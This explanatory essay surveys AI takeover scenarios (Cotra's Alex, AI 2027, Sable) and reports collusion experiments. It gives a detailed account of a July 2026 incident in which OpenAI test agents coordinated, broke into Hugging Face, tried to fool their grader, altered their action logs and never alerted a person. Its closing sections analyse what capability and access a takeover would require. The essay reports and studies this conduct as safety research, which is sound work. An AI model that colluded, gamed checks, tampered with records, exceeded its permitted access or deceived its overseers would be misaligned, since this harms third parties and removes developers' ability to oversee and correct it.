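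He argued that a project could build up its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. It would then know more than any rival, even if the rest of the world made more discoveries in total. He was answering the objection, which Hanson had also made, that no project could outpace the whole economy. Christiano replied that companies also trade for one another's private discoveries, so a project that refused to trade would fall behind.

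Kokotajlo later found another mistake, which was that he had measured the lead sometimes in discoveries and sometimes in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret discoveries while its rivals make 100 a year, so it is a year ahead. If AI raises the rivals' output to 1,000 a year, they can match those 100 discoveries in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret discoveries, which is hard if most of its own progress comes from public research. He withdrew the original argument. By then the catastrophe he found most plausible was a version of Part II of *What failure looks like*, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition against people.

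### Millions of copies of one scientist

Kokotajlo said little about the AI itself. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how a company might train a model that turns against the company. The fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a huge range of tasks, using human ratings as rewards, until Alex can do frontier scientific research.

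The raters sometimes reward Alex for telling them what they want to hear. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding this. Modern raters have mistaken beliefs too, so Alex's best strategy is to look honest and safe while deceiving people whenever that earns a higher score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Even an AI that wanted to help people would have to do this to score as well, so Magma can't tell from Alex's behaviour in training whether it wants to help. The developers in Bostrom's treacherous turn face the same problem.

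Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and sets them to work. The copies design better chips and earn money to buy more of them, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022. The staff can see that profits are rising but can't judge the decisions behind them.

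At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of its rewards than by earning them. Control would also help it pursue almost any other goal it had developed. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex learns to wait for a better chance.

Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if companies keep training the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and companies take only the obvious precautions. She adopts the first and third assumptions to simplify the argument and calls the exact story very unlikely.

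Cotra's conclusion depends most on the step from flattering raters to overthrowing them. Magma can reward or punish flattery, but it can't safely put Alex in a position to overthrow humanity and see what it does. Some researchers told her that training might favour honesty because it is a simpler strategy. She was not persuaded, since honesty would earn less reward.

### Rebel, wait or cooperate

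In 2023 Scott Alexander sketched several stories based on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the forecast, AI improves quickly but without sudden jumps, and people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants near human level.

An assistant with goals that people would reject has no very good option in this world. If it rebels alone, people will probably defeat it. If it waits, it can expect to work under close supervision, and the best that later systems can hope for is to join a faction that bargains for them. Alexander therefore describes an amnesty, in which a company or government rewards misaligned AI systems for turning themselves in. A system that did so might get its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then question it and recall every copy of the same model. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander consulted, worried mostly that people would break their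 promise of a reward.

Alexander expects that if AI systems become too powerful to control, people will be in a position like that of Native Americans among rival European powers. Native leaders who were losing a war sometimes invited Europeans to help, and their enemies then needed European allies too. The United States and China might similarly each give AI a little more power to keep up with the other. If there were many AI factions, people might keep their legal rights, because each faction might fear losing its own rights next. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

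The number of factions depends on where AI systems get their deepest goals. If the goals come from a model's original training, all its copies will be on the same side, and three to ten leading companies will produce three to ten factions. If companies change those goals when they adapt a model to each job, a missile-defence AI and a traffic AI built from the same model could be on different sides.

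### *AI 2027* and the bargain between two AI systems

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes almost month by month how an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. Even so, AI methods improve only about 50 times faster than they would with human researchers alone, because experiments also need computing power.

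In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only slightly to be honest. Agent-4 therefore cares about research and its own growth, and treats its instructions as a nuisance. It also runs the company's computer security. An older model, Agent-3, notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts their thinking, suggesting that they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

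Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4. OpenBrain uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but only Agent-4 can keep up, and it is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and skilful but ordinary lobbying. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control, although the economy is booming and hardly anyone is alarmed.

In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, realises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against people. Each convinces its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both armies hand more power to AI. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AI systems. It kills almost everyone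 in 2030, after the economy has stopped needing most people and they are living on generous state payments.

The two AI systems don't need to trust each other, because each country replaces its machines in stages and the new ones enforce the deal. If one system cheats when 30% of the machines have been replaced, it has to fight the replacements on its own side as well as all of the other side's machines. This works only if AI systems can build a successor with exactly the goals they choose, which people in this ending never manage to do.

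It matters even more that by 2027 OpenBrain's models had already switched from reasoning in words to reasoning in long lists of numbers, which people can't read. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a story closer to Bostrom's four phases. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable thinks better with more chips and doesn't reason in English. During the run it realises that its goals differ from its makers', and it finds a way to preserve its own goals through further training.

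Galvanic then sells access to Sable, so copies work inside many companies. Sable gets a copy of itself onto machines that Galvanic doesn't control, raises money and recruits people. Later it causes a disaster that leaves humanity weaker and more dependent on AI. For much of the story it avoids making itself far more intelligent because it isn't sure that a smarter version would keep its goals, so people are losing before a superintelligence exists.

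| Story | Ability at the start | Copies | Access people grant | Point of no return | Step that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Speeds up research; no level given | Not stated | Research, with large investment | When one project is far enough ahead | It keeps its secrets for years |
| Cotra, 2022 | Can do frontier science | Hundreds of thousands or millions | The internet and Magma's research | When a takeover is likely to succeed | Pleasing raters turns into seizing control |
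| Alexander, 2023 | Near human level | Millions | Much of the economy, perhaps the military | No single moment | Copies of a model share their deepest goals |
| *AI 2027* | Beats any person at AI research | 300,000, then 400,000 | Company security, then government and the military | About December 2027 | Agent-4 hides its reasoning |
| Sable, 2025 | Expert, with far more thinking time than a person | One run on 200,000 chips, then many copies | Customers' systems and the internet | Probably when it runs outside Galvanic unnoticed | Its goals survive further training |

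### When copies count as one system

Cotra calls a single model "Alex" but also describes its copies as a civilisation. At OpenBrain, people say "Agent-4 thinks" when they mean all 300,000 copies. People can hope to turn some copies against the rest only if the copies are separate systems, and this wording can obscure whether they are.

One test is whether the copies want the same outcome, whichever of them brings it about. Copies fail this test if each wants a high reward for itself. Another test is whether the copies share a memory, so that what one learns automatically reaches the others. The most useful test for safety is whether any copy could do better by making a deal with people or betraying the group.

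| Case | Same goal? | Shared memory? | Could one gain by defecting? | Best counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Agent-4 | Yes | Yes | No | One system |
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | No | No | Yes | Two colluding systems |
| Sable during its first run | Yes | Yes | No | One system |
| Copies of Sable at different companies | Yes | Only when in contact | Probably not | One system with poor communication |
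| Copies of Alex | Depends on what Alex learned to want | Not stated | Yes, if each wants its own reward | Unclear |

Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being switched off, which happens constantly in their work. The group as a whole protects itself, much as a company can outlive all its employees, so offering one copy safety in return for information would achieve nothing. Agent-5 is a different model, but it exists to serve Agent-4, so people could hardly divide those two either. People might have divided Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 by making one of them a better offer before the two systems reached their agreement. By these tests, *AI 2027* goes from one system to two colluding systems and back to one when Consensus-1 takes over.

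Shared memory affects how well copies of an AI can coordinate, even when no copy would ever defect. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain restricts the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The copies still have the same goals, but they find it harder to coordinate and can no longer act as one system. Outside experts discover what they have been doing, and the company shuts Agent-4 down.

Alex is the hardest case to classify because Cotra considers several things it might want. Magma could get copies of Alex to inform on one another by rewarding them for it if each cares only about its own reward, but probably not if they all want freedom from human control. Cotra writes as though the copies would act together, so her story requires them either to share a goal or to collude successfully.

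### What critics said and how the authors replied

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the forecasts behind the dates in *AI 2027*. One version of the forecasting model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings would take less than 50 months in total. The model therefore predicts unlimited ability in about four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

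The authors accepted some of the criticism. In July 2025 they announced changes that made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a graph because they had generated its original curve wrongly. They also pointed out that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates had been somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, had been 2030.

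In early 2026 the authors graded the story's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The story has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. A year's delay would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't change the reasons Agent-4 turns against them.

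Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the takeover itself, in which Consensus-1 gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI can cure most diseases by 2029, it should also help people detect and resist new ones. This is a good objection to the last year of the story, but it is weaker if the attacking AI also runs the defences, as Consensus-1 largely does by then. It is strongest if people have kept some defensive systems that don't depend on Consensus-1.

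The authors have since reconsidered their assumption that one American company would be well ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. According to a reader's comment, the scenario includes a treaty that allows one AI up to 25% of the resources in space and another up to 50%, and leaves the rest to human institutions. Closer competition brings more AI systems into the bargain, but if the comment is accurate, people still end up with a minority share.

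Critics of the Sable story mostly objected to its sudden start. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a rapid jump in ability without properly arguing for it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The plot partly supports him, because Sable does so much before it becomes superintelligent. But Sable still goes from a new product to a determined opponent in a single night, so Galvanic never has months of clumsy misbehaviour to learn from.

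Readers debated the same issue in comments on *The Problem*, an essay from the institute. One thought that takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before superintelligence. Another doubted that anyone could model that period with much confidence. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on either the factor of three or confident predictions that people would fail.

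### Why a detailed story is less likely than its conclusion

A story can't be more probable than the general claim it illustrates, because the claim is true whenever the story is. If a story has eight steps, each with a 75% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 10% chance. Adding names, dates and methods lowers the probability further, even though it makes the story easier to believe.

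Takeover could happen in many ways, so showing that one story is improbable doesn't show that takeover is improbable. Fifty mutually exclusive stories with a 0.5% chance each would add up to a 25% chance of takeover. But anyone who makes this argument has to give reasons for the other stories rather than assume they exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to playing against a chess program, where a beginner can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. The comparison holds only if AI will be that much more capable than people and will also act against them, and critics dispute both.

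The best criticisms therefore target steps that several stories share. If people could reliably read what an AI was thinking, Agent-4 and Sable would have trouble hiding their plans, and Alex would have trouble playing the training game. By contrast, if DeepCent were four months behind instead of two, *AI 2027* would need a few changes but could end the same way.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in detail partly to find questions they would otherwise have missed, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. According to *AI 2027*, they found the more hopeful ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They later used the same method on *AI 2040*, their own proposal for delaying superintelligence. Lawfare describes this "scenario scrutiny" as testing a policy by setting out in detail how it might work in practice. In *AI 2040*,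 the United States and China are very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

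## What AI agents have done together in experiments and in the July 2026 attack

Cowen saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, and Drexler thought designers could prevent it. By 2026 there was some direct evidence of collusion among AI agents. Agents had fixed prices in simulated markets, and in July more than a thousand OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone worked together to cheat on a test. About 700 of them attacked another company in the process.

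### Price-fixing in simulated markets

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has an AI agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had proposed that it and its rivals all charge the same prices. When the rivals raised their prices, it wrote that its coordination had worked. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. This single episode shows that the model can organise a cartel, but not how often it would or whether it would under milder instructions.

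Other researchers have used Cournot markets, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price in dollars is 120 minus their total output in units. If they compete, each produces 40 units and earns $1,600. If each produces only 30, the price rises from $40 to $60 and each earns $1,800. But if one firm then raises its output to 45, it earns $2,025 and the other earns $1,350. Collusion therefore lasts only if the firms compete repeatedly and can respond to cheating, which is one of Drexler's conditions.

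In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of competing firms that sold several products. The firms tended to divide the market, with each coming to dominate particular products, although nobody had told them to collude. This can harm buyers as much as an explicit agreement on prices.

In both cases, the agents made money for their owners, as instructed, at the customers' expense. This is a problem for competition law, but it provides little evidence about whether agents would work together against their owners.

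*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. Its agents share a task, but some may pursue a side interest at the group's expense. The researchers measure collusion by "regret", the group's best possible score minus its actual score. If three port agents could earn 100 points together, but two privately agree to favour their own cranes and the group earns 85, the regret is 15. Mistakes also produce regret, so the figure is most informative when compared with the same agents' regret without a private agreement.

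Most of the models showed some tendency to collude when the researchers gave them a secret channel. But they often colluded only "on paper", agreeing on a plan in their messages and then choosing actions that did the group little harm. Researchers therefore need to read the messages to find the plans and check the scores to avoid overestimating the damage. In these experiments the researchers had to supply the channel, whereas OpenAI's agents made their own.

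### How OpenAI's agents found one another

The fullest account of the July incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra also wrote the 2022 story about Alex. The investigation was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

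OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable the models were. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and some had large enough budgets to run for days.

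Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness could not be used in the way the test required. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

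About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, but that tool was not available in this test.

OpenAI traced improvised messages between agents back to training runs in May. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to agents using a message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the old messages, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing. The managers responsible for such incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed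 or failed to act on.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected OpenAI's grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, so they did not submit the answers they already had. They wanted to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

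The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
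| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents took part mainly to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. These reasons are hard to separate, because an agent could study an earlier attempt to see how it was graded. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Under either explanation, the agents wanted to pass the test, and many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help.

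On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours took part. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories.

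The agents did not find what they were looking for. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert.

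### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

The agent that started the main message board was running short of budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which then became the most important organiser on the board. The second agent issued hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the second agent.

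To solve the same problem, some agents tried to replace the programs they had been given with easier ones, some tried to alter the record of their actions, and some tried to interfere with the grading. Different coordinators emerged during the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into specialised jobs.

The agents also developed rules. A shared resource could have an "owner", and an agent could ask others to "hold" or "veto" an action. In one case the owner of a shared file disappeared, and a teammate announced a countdown before replacing it. Nobody objected, and the owner thanked the teammate when it returned. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so others could check who had sent them.

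The agents' organisation often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because none had answered. Another reacted furiously when its work was overwritten despite a hold. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They also say it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the grader.

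### Agents that gave up their own test

Several projects required an agent to risk its own result. For example, the agents could learn how grading began only if one submitted its work and arranged for information to reach the others afterwards. That agent would no longer be running, so it could not benefit. Other experiments could permanently break the program an agent had to attack, or end the agent's run.

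Agents called "recruiters" looked for volunteers, especially agents that had little budget left or were "poisoned", the group's term for agents that had already seen their answer and believed the grader would reject them for it. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result could help hundreds. The agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour its promise. Another volunteer got permission to go ahead on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

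The sacrifice was often small by the agent's own estimate. Suppose an agent gives itself a 1% chance of passing and thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of letting 300 others pass. By volunteering, it would give up 0.01 expected passes of its own and gain 15 for the others. An agent that cared only about its own result would still not volunteer. Many of the July agents acted less selfishly than that. They shared discoveries freely, and the investigators found very little bargaining and no clear free-riding.

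There were exceptions, including the agent that first proposed the grading experiment. It eventually decided that the information wasn't worth the risk to its own result, and removed its own version minutes before submitting.

It is also unclear why the volunteers agreed. Some described their actions as altruism, but one wrote that it should "obey the collective". OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, so it may have also done so in a setting where nobody wanted it to. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

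### Why no agent told a person

The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task, or asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen access. A third said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

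Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought, for signs that an agent had considered alerting a person. They found between three and six cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

None of the 1,200 agents reported a problem. That would be surprising if they had decided independently, but most were copies of one model, and nobody had given them an obvious way to report one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no one to report to, though they didn't look for a way. A few raised concerns on the message board instead. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to data, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. The veto worked as a safeguard here, but the agent that issued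 it was probably involved in the attack itself.

The result is evidence against any plan that relies on agents to report their peers without being asked. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, because the July agents were nearly identical, could exchange messages for days and had a common problem to solve. Drexler would have expected collusion to be easiest under those conditions.

At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations investigators found were small tests. The agents nearly always wanted to deceive the automated grader and showed little sign of trying to hide from OpenAI's staff. They were less open with Hugging Face, where some gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions.

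### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. This left out the earlier incidents in training, most of the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack. Some transcripts had gaps, and some communication took place elsewhere.

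OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledge that they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

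The most unusual limitation is that AI did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so people could read only a small part of them. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one analysis, they failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and in a second they suggested that the agent's conduct was less worrying because it had been approved on the message board.

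Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the analysing agents lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one. The number of messages and the break-in can be checked against ordinary computer records, and Hugging Face observed the attack independently. The counts of motives, and the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people, are more vulnerable to such lies because they depend much more on the analysing agents' judgement.

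### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded them for doing so, and that talk of rogue AI misdescribes what happened. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack a case of negligence.

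In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody similarly objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it worked out what it could do.

OpenAI's evidence supports much of this. In its review of training, OpenAI found cases where agents were rewarded after breaking out of the limits of a task. One agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased.

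In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim. OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

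However, the agents went beyond their instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that they didn't have permission to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Misra's explanation of how the agents came to behave this way is compatible with that description, since an AI can be misaligned because of what its training rewarded.

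Misra's account explains the group's own aims less well. An agent that ruins its chance of passing so that strangers can learn about the grader is not pursuing the task OpenAI gave it, whatever made it volunteer. This resembles what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, since an outsider could have predicted many agents' behaviour better from the group's project than from their individual assignments.

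Better security might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were willing to do. Techdirt reports that OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to work on tasks together, and at one point posed as its administrator.

### Collusion without a wish for lasting power

The agents in the July attack cooperated against the instructions of the people responsible for them, which is the kind of collusion that matters for a takeover. They had no shared plan at the start, and none needed to be far more capable than a person. But nearly all were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company. The attack is therefore much better evidence that copies will cooperate than that systems from rival developers would, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in *AI 2027*.

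The agents sought some kinds of power. Two-thirds of those in the sample sought credentials or computers that the group could share. These would be useful for many purposes, so seeking them is a modest example of instrumental convergence.

The agents wanted the resources for a limited purpose. The group's main organiser hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although it had helped to gain access that anyone seeking lasting power would have valued. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Agents that lost their access on 13 July waited for it to return or told the others that it was gone. Many had been willing to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive as individuals. That willingness would be less surprising in copies that cared about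 the group, like Agent-4's.

None of this shows that the same models would refuse a chance at lasting power. The agents had a few days and were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Later agents also used some of what the group had built. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the message board and began signing their messages as the earlier ones had. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

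## Which route needs the least capable AI

Whether AIs could take over depends on four things: how capable each one is, how many there are and how well they cooperate, what access they start with, and how vulnerable people are at the time. More of one can make up for less of another. In the July attack, for example, the agents broke into another company together, although none of them was far more capable than a skilled person.

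Suppose an AI needs to control five things, including the network, the payments and the gates, to run a port against its owners' wishes. It has a 50% chance of capturing each one. An AI that starts outside the port captures all five about 3% of the time. An AI that already runs three of them only has to capture two, so it succeeds 25% of the time. The outside AI would need a 76% chance of capturing each one to match that.

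In the scenarios that Sammy Martin compared in 2021, the ability an AI needs also depends on the resources it starts with and the opposition it faces. The system Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe starts with almost nothing and has to defeat everyone. The companies in Critch's Production Web already have factories and money, so they could take control with less ability. The single winning AI in Kokotajlo's scenario has a large project's resources, but it has to defeat other advanced AI systems as well as people, so Martin thought it would need almost as much ability as the system that starts with almost nothing.

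### How far ahead an AI would have to be

Martin gave two ways of estimating how large a lead a takeover requires, and they point in opposite directions.

The economic estimate starts from the fact that anyone trying to take over the world will face opposition from everyone else. They would therefore need a substantial fraction of the world's capability, whether measured by economic output, military power or computing power for AI. A company with 0.1% of world output would have to double its share about nine times to reach half, which would take either an extraordinary concentration of resources or a sudden jump in ability.

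The historical estimate is much lower, because people with no great advantage have repeatedly gained enormous power. In 1920 Adolf Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's wealth. Twenty years later he had what the researcher Kaj Sotala calls a *major strategic advantage*, in this case enough power to cause more than ten million deaths. Nobody has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. Martin thought Cyrus the Great of Persia came closest, ruling just under half of humanity, though population figures for the sixth century BC are very uncertain. Martin reasoned that if one man could get that far, ruling everyone might not take vastly more ability.

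That reasoning is based only on people who succeeded, but a great many ambitious people in 1920 never governed anything. It also leaves out the enemies that expansion creates. Hitler's conquests united enough opponents to destroy him by 1945, so the second half of the world may be much harder to take than the first.

The historical cases are more useful for showing where conquerors get their power. Hitler gained control of an existing state and army, and millions of people carried out his orders. An AI could similarly need far less than half the world's capability if people or other AI systems did what it wanted. The economic estimate is a better guide to an AI that has to fight everyone alone.

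Martin also noted that the lead an AI needs depends on how dangerous it looks. People are more likely to resist a system that openly seeks power from the start, so it can succeed only if it is more capable or people respond less effectively. A system that seems useful for years can wait to seek power openly until it is in a stronger position.

### One decisive skill

An AI might not need to be better than people at everything to take over. Martin sketched a scenario in which the system that takes over is hardly more capable than its rivals, but has one skill that nobody can counter. It could be exceptionally good at manipulating people, designing a deadly technology or breaking into computers. Such a system would not need a large general lead, but it could succeed only if society had a weakness that this skill could exploit and nobody fixed it first.

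The skills an AI needs to take over depend on what it already controls. If it has no resources, it mostly needs persuasion and hacking, because it has to capture machinery that belongs to other people. If it already runs factories and drones, it needs to be good at using them.

A destructive skill is also not enough to keep power. Suppose an AI of roughly human ability designs a disease that kills most people. Power stations would soon fail without repairs, and the AI's computers would stop. It would have to wait until robots could maintain power stations and make chips, or threaten people into continuing to work. An AI that gains power through persuasion avoids this problem because the people it wins over keep the machinery running. But persuading one official is much easier than persuading a whole government while rivals, journalists and other AI systems argue the opposite.

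### When people are already weakened

A takeover also requires less capable AI if society is already in trouble, as in "Compounding Disasters", Martin's scenario of repeated AI accidents, and in Part II of *What failure looks like*. A crisis weakens people and also gives systems that can't communicate an obvious moment to act, which game theorists call a *Schelling point*. Similarly, two friends who get separated at a station might both go to the main clock because it is the obvious place to meet.

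However, early disasters are also warnings. A government that has lost a city to malfunctioning weapons has a strong reason to restrict AI, even if it would struggle to do so. This path can therefore work with less capable AI, but only if people make much worse decisions.

Modestly capable AI systems can cause some disasters without taking over. Martin described countries that hand their drones and factories to AI systems, each of which faithfully serves its own government. The systems misjudge one another and commit themselves to a war that nobody can call off. Enormous numbers of people could die through this failure of cooperation.

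Ordinary faults show how much depends on a few pieces of equipment and software. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) describes disruptions that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The causes that emerged were a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and a router installation, though some people had suspected AI. A takeover would require far more, because it would have to last while people were trying to end it.

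### What numbers can replace

Clarke and Martin pointed out that cooperating AI systems can take control when each is less capable than a lone system would have to be. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the stronger argument that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity because there would be so much of it.

His argument relies on the remaining hardware overhang, since the machines that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it:

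*copies running for a year = calculations used in training / (calculations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)*

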